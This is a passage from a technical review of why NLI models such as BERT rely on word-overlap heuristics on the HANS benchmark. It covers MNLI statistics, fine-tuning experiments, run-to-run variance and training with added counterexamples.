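The first part of the variance comes from each pair separately, and the second from pairs that change together. For BERT on MNLI, the two parts are of similar size. On HANS, the standard deviation of the accuracy was 1.51 percentage points, and without the second part it would have been 0.10. The variance is about 230 times what 30,000 unrelated pairs would produce, so the score is roughly as stable as one based on 130 unrelated pairs. That is stable enough to show that a model accepts nearly everything, but it is a reason for caution about differences of a point or two between models. The average also depends on which constructions McCoy's group included and gives each equal weight, so it doesn't measure how often a model would go wrong on everyday text.

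The merged labels are also a problem because a model gets credit on a counterexample for any answer other than "entailment", whatever its reason. The negation words in McCoy and Linzen's pairs had this effect. Picking one of the three labels at random would also get 67 percent of the counterexamples right, and 33 percent of the entailed pairs. BERT still did badly when the labels were merged before training, scoring 4, 2 and 20 percent on the three groups of counterexamples. But a higher score on the counterexamples may only mean that a model answers "entailment" less often. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that, for all three heuristics, models that did better on the counterexamples tended to do worse on the entailed pairs. Models that avoided the constituent heuristic were also likely to do poorly on ordinary NLI data. The paper conjectures that these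 models had failed to learn syntax rather than found a better way of reasoning.

Papers therefore need to report scores for both halves of HANS, because a single overall score hides the failure almost completely. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50 percent overall, the same as one that guesses at random. DA, ESIM and SPINN average between 50 and 51 percent over the six groups and BERT averages 55, which looks like guessing, although these models answer "entailment" almost every time. Higher averages are also ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues found an average of 61.6 percent for BERT in one experiment, which could come from a model that gets about 62 percent of both kinds right, or from one that accepts every valid hypothesis and 77 percent of the invalid ones. Some recent work does report a separate score for the counterexamples. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning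 Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), for example, gives baseline scores of 39 percent for a Llama model and 45 percent for a Qwen model.

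## Why models learn to trust word overlap

Fine-tuning fits a model to labeled pairs, and the pairs in MNLI heavily favor the overlap rules. But the data cannot be the only cause of the error, because different models trained on MNLI fail to different degrees, and so do copies of the same model.

### The balance of evidence in MNLI

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs that fall under each heuristic. The heuristics are nested, so the top row of the table includes the pairs in the other two rows.

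| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | How often the rule is right | Contradicting pairs as a share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% | 0.066% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% | 0.018% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% | 0.015% |

Of the 2,419 MNLI training pairs with lexical overlap, 2,158 are entailments, so a model that accepts every hypothesis built only from the premise's words is right on about 89 percent of them. The 261 counterexamples are spread among 392,702 training pairs, so a model trained in batches of 32 sees one about every 47 batches. If MNLI's development set of 9,815 pairs has the same mix, the model would get only six or seven pairs wrong by following this rule, too few to noticeably change its score.

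Even the 261 counterexamples are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right without syntax, using another shortcut: answer "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears. If this shortcut doesn't make the model wrong on any of the supporting pairs, only 128 errors remain and the overlap rule is right 94 percent of the time.

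The imbalance probably comes from how people write hypotheses. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suggest that crowdworkers save effort by reusing the premise's words when writing a sentence that follows from it. McCoy's group conjectures that any NLI dataset collected this way will have the same bias. Newer work fits that conjecture. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, measures overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in both sentences. Even after its makers filtered the data to balance the labels, average overlap was 0.41 for entailment, 0.34 for contradiction and 0.30 for neutral. A rule that uses only overlap scored 54 percent on the normal part of the dataset, though only 40 percent on the hard part. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) finds signs of the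 same cue in the "hard" subset of SNLI, which is meant to exclude examples whose label can be guessed from the hypothesis alone.

The counts have a weakness as an explanation, though, because subset pairs of both kinds are rare. Together they make up 0.6 percent of MNLI's training set. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses a measure called predictivity for how well a feature f on its own gives the label y:

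α = P(y = sign(f(x)))

Suppose a third of MNLI's pairs are entailments. A model that always answers "non-entailment" is then right 66.7 percent of the time. If it switches to "entailment" only for subset hypotheses, it gets 2,158 more pairs right and 261 more wrong, raising its accuracy to 67.1 percent. That gain is only about half a point, yet some models follow the rule almost without exception. They probably learn a broader rule from the other 99 percent of the pairs, and that rule also covers subset hypotheses.

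### How few examples it takes

Experiments with very small training sets support this. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, tested whether BERT already has the bias before it sees any NLI data. They wrote each pair as a single text with a blank between the two sentences and compared the probabilities BERT gave to "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the missing word, which requires no fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned BERT in the same format on samples of MNLI, either drawn at random or balanced so that different levels of overlap were equally common. The table gives the percentage of HANS pairs that BERT labeled correctly.

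| Training examples per label | Random sample: follows | Random sample: does not follow | Balanced sample: follows | Balanced sample: does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.5 | 53.1 | – | – |
| 16 | 73.2 | 34.4 | 95.6 | 9.3 |
| 32 | 98.3 | 3.3 | 82.2 | 21.5 |
| 64 | 99.4 | 1.1 | 69.8 | 35.1 |
| 128 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 95.7 | 7.7 |
| 512 | 100 | 0.1 | 86.8 | 15.8 |

Before fine-tuning, BERT accepted only slightly more valid hypotheses than invalid ones. After fine-tuning on 32 examples per label, it accepted nearly all of both. Rajaee's group concludes that the bias comes from fine-tuning, not pretraining. Balancing the training sample helped, but unevenly, and some of the balanced scores varied by more than 20 points between runs.

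The zero in the first row is less informative than it looks, because untrained BERT got only 42 percent on MNLI, where guessing gets about 33. A model that can hardly do the task has little opportunity to show a bias. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, had earlier run a similar experiment with the larger version of RoBERTa, which did better on MNLI without fine-tuning. It scored 51.1 percent there and 62.6 percent on HANS. After fine-tuning on 512 examples per label, its MNLI accuracy rose to 84.3 percent, but its HANS accuracy fell to 54.8 percent. On the lexical overlap pairs in HANS, the fine-tuned model accepted all the valid hypotheses and more than 90 percent of the invalid ones. More passes over the same examples did not change the pattern, so the number of examples seems to matter more than the number of training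 steps.

Utama's group explains the decline as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. To test this, they added a penalty for moving each weight θᵢ away from its pretrained value θᵢ*:

L = α L_FT + (1 − α) (λ/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_FT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α (unrelated to predictivity) sets the balance between the two terms. With the penalty, HANS accuracy after 512 examples per label was 60.2 percent, compared with 54.8 percent without it, and MNLI accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The model therefore kept most of the HANS accuracy it would otherwise have lost. However, these are overall HANS scores, and a penalty that slows all learning would also slow the learning of a shortcut. Freezing the lower 18 layers had a similar effect on HANS (61.6 percent) but lowered MNLI accuracy by eight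 points.

BERT changed surprisingly fast, given how few relevant examples it saw. By McCoy's counts, a random sample of 96 pairs, 32 per label, contains on average about half a pair that supports the lexical overlap heuristic and 0.06 pairs that contradict it. Many such samples contain no pair whose hypothesis uses only the premise's words, yet after training, BERT accepted nearly every hypothesis of this kind in HANS. Its MNLI accuracy also rose, so it had not simply learned to label everything as entailment. The most likely source is partial overlap, because entailed hypotheses throughout the data tend to share more words with their premises.

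Rajaee's group also studied partial overlap. They trained models on all of MNLI in the ordinary way and tested them on SNLI examples sorted by the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Hypothesis words found in the premise | BERT: entailment | BERT: non-entailment | RoBERTa: entailment | RoBERTa: non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
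| All | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0, under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

At the bottom of the table, where premise and hypothesis share few words, the models make the opposite error. BERT misses almost half of the entailments there, which Rajaee's group calls the reverse word-overlap bias. Some of these errors may occur because entailments with little overlap are harder to recognize. To get from "A couple sits in the grass" to "People are outside", a model needs to know that grass is usually outdoors. Non-entailment can be easier to detect, as when the premise describes a woman sitting in a tree and the hypothesis describes her beating eggs.

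The top two rows are harder to explain by a smooth preference for overlap. BERT rejects 83 percent of the invalid hypotheses when one or two words are new and 13 percent when none are. The 13 percent may be too low, since Rajaee's group warns that SNLI's rare types of pair contain noisy examples, but mislabeled pairs are unlikely to explain a 70-point gap. A model would produce this pattern if it looked for words in the hypothesis that the premise doesn't support. If the premise has two men in wheelchairs and the hypothesis has two women, the word "women" is enough to reject the hypothesis. A subset hypothesis has no such word, so a model that relies on this check accepts it. The check would work for most of MNLI, and a model could learn it without seeing any subset pairs.

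### Missing syntax or a missing link

A model that only checks the hypothesis for words the premise doesn't support ignores sentence structure. Min and colleagues give two possible explanations. Under the representational inadequacy hypothesis, the model cannot represent structure. Under the missed connection hypothesis, it can, but nothing in training connected structure with inference.

McCoy's group favors the missing connection as the explanation for BERT's errors. They cite Yoav Goldberg's finding that pretrained BERT does well at choosing verb forms that agree with the subject, which requires telling the subject of a sentence from its object. Yet after fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT got 0 percent on HANS pairs that swap subject and object. Because MNLI is tiny compared with the pretraining text, McCoy's group thinks fine-tuning is unlikely to have destroyed the ability. MNLI just didn't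 train BERT to use it. Other researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, on BERT's internal vectors and can recover who did what to whom with more than 90 percent accuracy.

But a probe is also a trained model, and it may find the answer by combining information that BERT never combines. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) notes that other researchers have criticized the method extensively for this kind of reason. Agreement is also easier than inference. A model can pick "are" after "the girls" by tracking one noun, while the swapped pairs require it to compare roles across two sentences. The 0 percent also comes from a single training run, and other runs did better.

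The tree-based model SPINN trained on the same pairs as ESIM but did somewhat better on the constituent counterexamples. McCoy's group infers from this that MNLI contains some signal against the heuristics and that a model built around parse trees can pick it up. SPINN's lead is largest for clauses under "if" or "unless" (29 percent against 2) and for clauses after "or" (20 against 3). Both models score 0 on passives.

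SPINN's results are weak evidence that the architecture is to blame, because SPINN rejects more hypotheses in general. It accepts only 89 percent of the clauses after "and", which follow from the premise, and still accepts 80 percent of the clauses after "or", which don't. SPINN receives the structure of every sentence as a parse tree but mostly doesn't use it. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) suggests that the same could happen even with graphs that represent a sentence's meaning. The graph for "The judge and the president advised the scientist" shares most of its nodes with the graph for "The scientist advised the judge", so a model could learn to count shared nodes instead of shared words.

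*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) identifies attention heads (components that move information between words) that help the language model Gemma 3 1B connect a displaced phrase with its place in the sentence. For example, in "I know what you recognized", "what" is the object of "recognized". Multiplying the output of these heads by 1.5 raised HANS accuracy from 52.3 to 54.9 percent, and multiplying it by 0.8 lowered accuracy to 51.6. This is what one would expect if the model has syntactic information that it underuses. But the effect is small, and a model that simply answered "entailment" less often could also produce it.

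### Features that are easy to find

If BERT has both kinds of information, something must make it prefer word overlap. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, propose that the choice depends on how easily the model can extract each feature and on how much evidence the training data contain against the shortcut. They call the feature that really determines the label the target, t, and the shortcut the spurious feature, s. The evidence against the shortcut is the share of training examples that have s without t:

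s-only rate = |D_s-only| / |D|

They measure how easy a feature is to extract by its minimum description length (MDL). A classifier learns to detect the feature from a growing portion of the data. At each step, they count the bits needed to send someone the labels of the next portion, given the classifier's predictions. The MDL is the total number of bits. An easy feature has a low MDL because the classifier soon predicts well, and good predictions reduce the number of bits needed. The ratio MDL(s) / MDL(t), where s is the shortcut and t is the target, is near 1 when the target is as easy to extract as the shortcut and near 0 when it is much harder.

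Lovering's group first tried this on artificial data. A small recurrent network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was always whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target was whether the sequence contained a 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network ignored the shortcut completely once 0.1 percent of the training examples contradicted it. When the target was whether the first number equaled the last, the ratio was 0.001, and the network kept using the shortcut even when a large part of the training data contradicted it.

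They then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2, along with a simpler network, on 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one dataset, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. Again, models used the target more when it was relatively easy to extract, and the correlation was statistically significant.

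In MNLI the s-only rate for word overlap is 0.066 percent, lower than any nonzero rate in these experiments. Word overlap is also surely easier to detect than who did what to whom. BERT therefore behaves as this account predicts, but Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the relationship is causal. MNLI also differs from their training sets, which never contain the target without the shortcut. About 98 percent of MNLI's entailed hypotheses include at least one word that the premise lacks, which should make a model less likely to rely on full overlap than on the "contains a 2" feature.

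Researchers also have no agreed way to measure ease. *Sometimes less is more* uses the newer term "availability" and lists several competing definitions. Some researchers count the straight pieces in the boundary that separates the classes, others count the parameters a model needs to learn the feature, and others check whether a simple classifier can extract the feature from an untrained network. Unless researchers fix their measure beforehand, as Lovering's group did, they may be tempted to call a feature easy because models learned it.

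*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. The description consists of a rule and corrections for its mistakes. The rule's length stays fixed as the dataset grows, but the corrections get longer, so a complicated rule shortens the total description only when there are enough data. In the paper's experiments, which include images of handwritten digits, trained networks shifted from one feature to another as the amount of data changed, roughly as the theory predicts.

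The same reasoning gives a rough figure for MNLI. Suppose a model knows only that a subset hypothesis follows with probability 0.892. The labels of the 2,419 subset pairs then cost

2,419 × (−0.892 log₂ 0.892 − 0.108 log₂ 0.108) ≈ 1,190 bits,

or about 150 bytes. A perfect theory of when subset hypotheses follow would save at most that much on these pairs, so it is worth learning only if the model can express it in less. For a network that starts from nothing, the syntax of English costs far more. A pretrained network has already paid much of that cost and might need only to connect what it knows to the label. This would explain why pretraining helps, although neither a network nor its training algorithm literally minimizes description length.

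### Rare counterexamples

Pretraining helps. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned several models on the same MNLI data for 20 passes each. BERT without pretraining scored 49.9 percent on HANS, which is chance level. Pretrained BERT scored 62.5 percent in its smaller version and 71.4 in its larger one, and RoBERTa scored 74.1 and 77.1. Overall HANS scores can mislead, but Rajaee's group reports results for valid hypotheses and counterexamples separately for the smaller models. Both models accepted 98.5 percent of the valid hypotheses, while BERT rejected 29 percent of the counterexamples and RoBERTa 48 percent. RoBERTa is therefore better at telling the two apart, rather than just answering "entailment" less often.

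Tu's group argues that pretrained models do better because they learn more from the few counterexamples in MNLI. The group counted 727 of these, while McCoy's counted 261. Neither paper explains the difference, which may come from how their programs split and match words. Even 727 pairs are less than 0.2 percent of the training set. To test the argument, Tu's group removed non-entailed training pairs in order of word overlap, highest first. HANS accuracy fell steadily, and most of the pretrained models were close to chance once 6.4 percent of the training data had been removed. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not lower accuracy.

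That is good evidence that high-overlap pairs matter, but 6.4 percent of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so nearly all of those removed had at least one hypothesis word that wasn't in the premise. A more targeted experiment used Quora Question Pairs, 364,000 pairs of questions labeled by whether they mean the same thing. Tu's group trained BERT on it together with several other datasets and tested it on questions with rearranged words, where it scored 45.9 percent. Removing 228 counterexamples from the Quora data before training lowered the score to 38.2 percent, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3 percent.

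BERT did best on the type of counterexample that is most common in MNLI. Of the 727 counterexamples there, 85 percent are of the lexical overlap type, in which the hypothesis is not an unbroken run of the premise. BERT scored 76 percent on that part of HANS, against 59 for constituents and 53 for subsequences. Counterexamples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stopped improving after about five passes through the training data, while its accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap improved until about the tenth.

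Rajaee's group concludes that counterexamples do not play the main role. They gave a trained BERT model extra practice on 66,000 difficult MNLI pairs, which raised its score on the HANS counterexamples from 29.3 to 55.9 percent. When they removed from the extra practice all 782 non-entailed pairs whose hypothesis used only the premise's words, the score was still 50.3. But the model had already seen those pairs in its ordinary training, so the experiment shows only that most of the gain didn't depend on seeing them again. The 5.6-point drop is also not negligible, since the removed pairs made up only about 1 percent of the extra practice. For RoBERTa, removing all the non-entailed pairs with at least 80 percent overlap lowered the score by 8.9 points.

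Results from Rajaee's group cast doubt on the value of longer training. When the group fine-tuned for 20 passes instead of three, BERT's score on the counterexamples rose only from 29.3 to 32.6 percent, and RoBERTa's did not change.

### The luck of the run

With only a few hundred such pairs among 392,702, what a model learns from them depends heavily on chance. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI from the same pretrained weights, varying only the random starting values of the small output layer and the order of the training pairs. On MNLI's development set, all the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and on average two copies gave the same label to 93 percent of the pairs. But on the lexical overlap counterexamples in HANS, their scores ranged from 5 to 55 percent. The table breaks these scores down for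 some of the constructions.

| Counterexample type | Lowest of 100 runs (%) | Average (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Noun taken from a prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Noun taken from a relative clause | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Passive turned into active, roles reversed | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Clause mistaken for an object | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Clause under "if" or "unless" | 14 | 41 | 70 |
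| Clause after "or" | 0 | 0 | 3 |

McCoy's group suspects that the loss has many local minima (sets of weights that no small change can improve) and that nothing in fine-tuning favors one over another. The counts from MNLI make this plausible. Two models can treat subset hypotheses completely differently and still have nearly the same training loss, so small chance differences early in training can determine which one results. More recent work still finds this spread. Ravuru and Srivastava report an accuracy of 9.5 ± 9.8 percent for ordinary BERT on the same group of counterexamples, while its MNLI accuracy varied by only 0.2 points.

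*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* looks for these minima in McCoy's 100 models. Take two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and move in a straight line from one to the other by mixing their weights. If the loss stays low along the way, the two lie in the same basin. If it rises, a barrier separates them, whose height is

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − (αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)) ], with α between 0 and 1.

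The researchers compared the five models that did best on the lexical overlap counterexamples with the five that did worst. There was little or no barrier between models in the same group but a clear one between the groups, even when the researchers measured the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs. They then sorted all the models into two clusters, using the largest barrier on any part of the line between two models as the distance between them. A model's position relative to the clusters was a much better predictor of its HANS score than the sharpness of its minimum, which researchers often associate with poor generalization.

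*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the two groups as generalizing models, which use syntax, and heuristic models, which treat sentences as bags of words. The name "generalizing" overstates what the first group does. Models in that basin do better on reordered words, but they tend to follow the constituent heuristic, a less crude shortcut that requires some grammar. The boundary between the groups is gradual, since models near the edge of a basin behave a little like those on the other side.

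Further training doesn't reliably correct a model that has learned the overlap heuristic. The connectivity paper followed models during training on Quora Question Pairs. Heuristic models near the edge of their basin sometimes drifted into the other one, but those near the center moved deeper into their own.

However, chance cannot explain why the errors are all toward accepting the hypothesis. Random variation alone should make some runs reject too much, but none of the 100 runs rejected more than 14 percent of the subsequence counterexamples. The data and the pretrained weights seem to be why a model relies on word overlap at all, and the seed affects how much it does.

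### Results that would tell the explanations apart

Most of these explanations are compatible. If MNLI barely penalizes the overlap rule, several ways of treating subset hypotheses will have almost the same loss. Pretraining can then make the ones that use syntax easier to learn, and the random seed can determine which one a particular run ends up with. But the explanations do make different predictions in a few places.

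Forgetting and a scarcity of counterexamples could each explain why RoBERTa gets worse on HANS after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. If forgetting were the main cause, fine-tuning on all of MNLI should lower the score further. But the larger RoBERTa scored 62.6 percent with no fine-tuning, 54.8 after 512 examples per label in Utama's experiment, and 77.1 after full training in Tu's. A sample with 512 examples per label contains about one counterexample by McCoy's count and about three by Tu's, while the full dataset has hundreds. The recovery favors scarcity, although the comparison is inexact because the two groups used different fine-tuning methods.

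One could test whether models learn the rule from subset pairs or from overlap in general by removing all the subset pairs from MNLI, both the entailed ones and the counterexamples, and training on the rest. If the model still accepted the invalid hypotheses in HANS, it would have learned to do so without the 2,158 supporting pairs. The experiments with small samples suggest that the model would still accept them.

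To tell whether a model lacks syntactic knowledge or has it but fails to connect it to inference, Min and colleagues propose training the model on counterexamples of one construction and testing it on others. A model that already has the knowledge should improve on all of them, while one that lacks it should have to learn each construction separately. When they trained BERT on counterexamples with swapped subjects and objects, it improved on several other constructions but still did poorly on passives.

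The 100 runs support the same conclusion. Scores on swaps vary widely, so BERT can evidently learn to get them right, but training on MNLI doesn't determine whether it will. Every run failed on passives, so either BERT lacks something it needs or every run learned the same wrong rule. One possible rule is to often reject hypotheses that reorder the premise's words but accept those that only delete some of them. Among the lexical overlap counterexamples, only the passives keep the premise's words in their original order, since deleting "were" and "by" produces the hypothesis. A model that followed this rule would therefore reject many of the swaps and accept every passive.

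## Adding counterexamples to the training data

If models rely on word overlap because MNLI contains so few counterexamples, adding more should help. This is the simplest form of subset-robust training, which is any change to the data or training objective meant to stop a model from relying on word overlap. It works almost perfectly on the added constructions. But a model can get those right by learning a separate exception for each one, so tests on constructions missing from the added pairs are more informative.

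### Near-perfect scores on HANS

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the thirty HANS templates, none identical to a pair in HANS, and added them to the MNLI training set, increasing its size by about 8 percent. The table gives the four models' percentage of correct answers after training on the larger set, with the earlier MNLI scores for comparison.

| Model | MNLI before | MNLI after | Follows: lexical overlap | Follows: subsequence | Follows: constituent | Does not follow: lexical overlap | Does not follow: subsequence | Does not follow: constituent |
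|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72.4 | 66.0 | 94 | 98 | 96 | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| ESIM | 77.3 | 77.6 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SPINN | 67.0 | 63.9 | 92 | 100 | 99 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| BERT | 84.1 | 84.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

ESIM and BERT went from accepting nearly all the counterexamples to rejecting all of them. Neither lost accuracy on MNLI, but DA and SPINN did. BERT's gain of 0.3 points on MNLI is too small to be meaningful, since 100 copies of BERT trained on the same data differed by up to 1.2 points.

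DA ignores word order, but it can detect words such as "if", "or" and "probably", which was enough for it to reject all the constituent counterexamples. It can't tell when a subject and object have been swapped, and it still accepted most of the lexical overlap counterexamples.

These results show that the design of ESIM and BERT doesn't prevent them from doing well on HANS. But the new pairs follow the same thirty sentence patterns as the test, so a model could score 100 percent by memorizing the right label for each pattern.

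### Constructions left out of training

To check for memorization, McCoy's group repeated the experiment five times, each time training the model without six of the 30 templates and then testing it on those six. For seven constructions, they withheld the counterexamples and the most similar valid inferences together. The table shows BERT's percentage of correct answers on both, first after ordinary training on MNLI and then after training that included the other 24 templates.

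| Withheld construction | Does not follow: MNLI only | Does not follow: with added pairs | Follows: MNLI only | Follows: with added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" / "certainly" | 8 | 84 | 100 | 96 |
| Reordered or shortened sentence with a prepositional phrase | 25 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Reordered or shortened sentence with a relative clause | 18 | 84 | 99 | 100 |
| Clause after "or" / "and" | 1 | 44 | 100 | 100 |
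| Clause outside the "unless" / "although" | 0 | 17 | 100 | 97 |
| "Said that" / "knew that" | 22 | 98 | 99 | 43 |
| Clause under "unless" / "because" | 50 | 100 | 100 | 3 |

The adverbs are a clear success. BERT learned to treat "probably" and "certainly" differently, even though none of the added pairs contained either word. It had presumably learned from the other templates that a clause in the premise may not be true, and it could combine this with what it had already learned about the two adverbs.

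In the last row, BERT correctly rejected every clause under "unless" and similar words, but it also rejected 97 percent of the clauses under words like "because", which do follow from the premise. The added pairs made BERT worse at telling the two kinds apart, lowering its average accuracy from 75 percent to about 52. BERT also got worse at some simple deletions. When the group withheld the template for "The actor and the professor shouted", BERT accepted "The professor shouted" only 38 percent of the time, down from 98.

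Passives give the strongest evidence that BERT can replace one shortcut with another. In one run, the training data included passive premises with hypotheses that do not follow, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" with "The senators helped the managers", but none with hypotheses that do follow. BERT then scored 0 percent on valid passive pairs, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" with "The tourists supported the authors", although it had accepted all such pairs after ordinary training. In another run, the training data included the valid passive pairs but not the invalid ones, and BERT accepted every invalid passive pair.

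In both runs, BERT gave every passive the only label passives had in the added pairs. A model that understood the construction could have worked out the missing half, because "The authors were supported by the tourists" shows who supported whom. BERT seems instead to have learned to base its label on the presence of a passive. The other three models also scored 0 percent on both tests. Each model was trained only once per withheld set, and HANS scores vary a lot between runs, but eight scores of zero are unlikely to be due to chance.

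Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, found a similar exchange of shortcuts in artificial data. They trained 1,191 small recurrent networks on the same kind of number sequences that Lovering's group used, again with the presence of a 2 as the shortcut, and added from 0 to 100,000 counterexamples of each type. When counterexamples made up less than about 1 percent of the data, the networks tended to adopt a new rule about the 2 instead of the intended feature. For example, a network that had treated the absence of a 2 as a sign of one class began to treat it as a sign of the other.

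With more counterexamples, the networks learned the intended feature if it was easy to detect. When the feature was harder, such as whether any two neighboring numbers were equal, they often stopped relying on the 2 without fully learning what to use instead. Jha and colleagues conclude that gains from added data can mislead when researchers test only the phenomenon they targeted. The comparison with BERT is loose because these networks had no pretraining. Still, the 1,000 one-sided passives made up only about 0.24 percent of BERT's training data, well within the range where the small networks replaced one bad rule with another.

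McCoy's group also tried the augmented BERT on the comparative sentences of Dasgupta's group, where it improved mainly on the short ones.

### Teaching a single construction

Training on 24 templates makes it hard to tell which of them helped with the other six. Min and colleagues therefore changed only one or two constructions and added far fewer pairs, to see whether the benefit would spread. Their program made the new pairs from MNLI's own sentences:

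1. It searched the parse trees for sentences whose subject and object are both full noun phrases, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos". It skipped pronouns, the verbs "be" and "have", and the telephone conversations, which have noisier parses.
2. For **inversion**, it swapped subject and object: "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". These hypotheses got the label "neutral".
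3. For **passivization**, it produced a passive with the same meaning ("16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection") or one with the roles reversed ("This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos").
4. It used the new sentence as a hypothesis and paired it either with the original MNLI premise or with the sentence it came from.

The group didn't check whether the new sentences made sense. For example, "The carriage made a lot of noise" became "A lot of noise made the carriage". Some labels were also wrong, because swapping the subject and object of a verb like "met" gives a sentence that does follow from the original. The sets had 101, 405 or 1,215 pairs, the largest being only 0.3 percent of the size of MNLI. The group trained BERT at least five times with each set and compared the results with 100 runs of ordinary training. MNLI accuracy stayed at about 84 percent throughout.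 The table gives the percentage of lexical overlap counterexamples in HANS that BERT rejected, which was 28 percent after ordinary training.

| Added pairs | 101 pairs | 405 pairs | 1,215 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, with the source sentence as premise | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| Inversion, with the MNLI premise | 7 | 40 | 44 |
| Passivization, with the source sentence as premise | 41 | 43 | 31 |
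| Passivization, with the MNLI premise | 23 | 35 | 54 |
| Both, with the source sentence as premise | 32 | 64 | 71 |
| Both sentences shuffled, random label | 26 | 19 | 35 |

Pairing an inverted sentence with its source works best, probably because only this change reliably produces counterexamples to the overlap rule. The two sentences have the same words, apart from the verb ending. The other changes can produce hypotheses with words the premise lacks. In the El Greco example, the MNLI premise is "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection", which lacks the word "contain", and a passive hypothesis also adds "is" and "by". A model could learn to reject hypotheses with added words and still accept every hypothesis that uses only the premise's words. To explain the weak effect of passivization, Min's group suggests that BERT may learn to pay attention to word order only when it sees a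 marker like "by".

Tripling the best set from 405 to 1,215 pairs made little difference. The next table shows how far the effect of the 1,215 inverted pairs spread. As before, its last two columns cover the most similar valid inferences.

| Construction in HANS | Does not follow: before | Does not follow: after | Follows: before | Follows: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 100 | – | – |
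| Noun taken from a prepositional phrase | 41 | 89 | 100 | 86 |
| Noun taken from a relative clause | 33 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Two objects joined by "and" | 45 | 81 | 83 | 66 |
| Passive turned into active | 1 | 13 | 100 | 67 |
| All subsequence cases | 5 | 23 | 99 | 85 |
| All constituent cases | 13 | 18 | 99 | 97 |

None of the added pairs specifically targeted nouns taken from relative clauses or prepositional phrases, yet BERT improved greatly on both. This is good evidence for the missed connection hypothesis, at least for these constructions, because a few hundred pairs are unlikely to have taught BERT what a relative clause is.

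The effect on the other two heuristics is much weaker than it appears from the counterexample scores alone. On the subsequence cases, BERT's rejection rate rose by 18 points for invalid hypotheses but also by 14 points for valid ones, so its average accuracy rose only from 52 to 54 percent. Much of the improvement on the counterexamples came from one construction, "The managers heard the secretary resigned", where accuracy rose from 2 to 50 percent. On the constituent cases, average accuracy rose by less than two points. Swapping subjects and objects teaches a model about word order, which doesn't help it determine whether a clause after "or" is true.

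On passives, BERT did worse than chance, accepting 87 percent of the invalid hypotheses and 67 percent of the valid ones. It may have partly learned to reject hypotheses that reorder the premise's words, since only the valid passives reorder them. But BERT must have learned more than that, because it accepted conclusions like "The judges admired the athlete" from "The athlete who the judges admired called the manager" 76 percent of the time, while rejecting at least 81 percent of each kind of invalid reordering.

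Min's group takes BERT's failure on passives as a sign that it may lack the necessary representation and would need many more examples. Training on 1,215 pairs made by passivization didn't help either, since BERT then rejected only 1 percent of the invalid passives in HANS. However, those pairs had the passive in the hypothesis, while HANS has it in the premise, so BERT might still be able to learn the construction from suitable examples. It scored perfectly after HANS-like training, so it can at least learn the right labels for that template.

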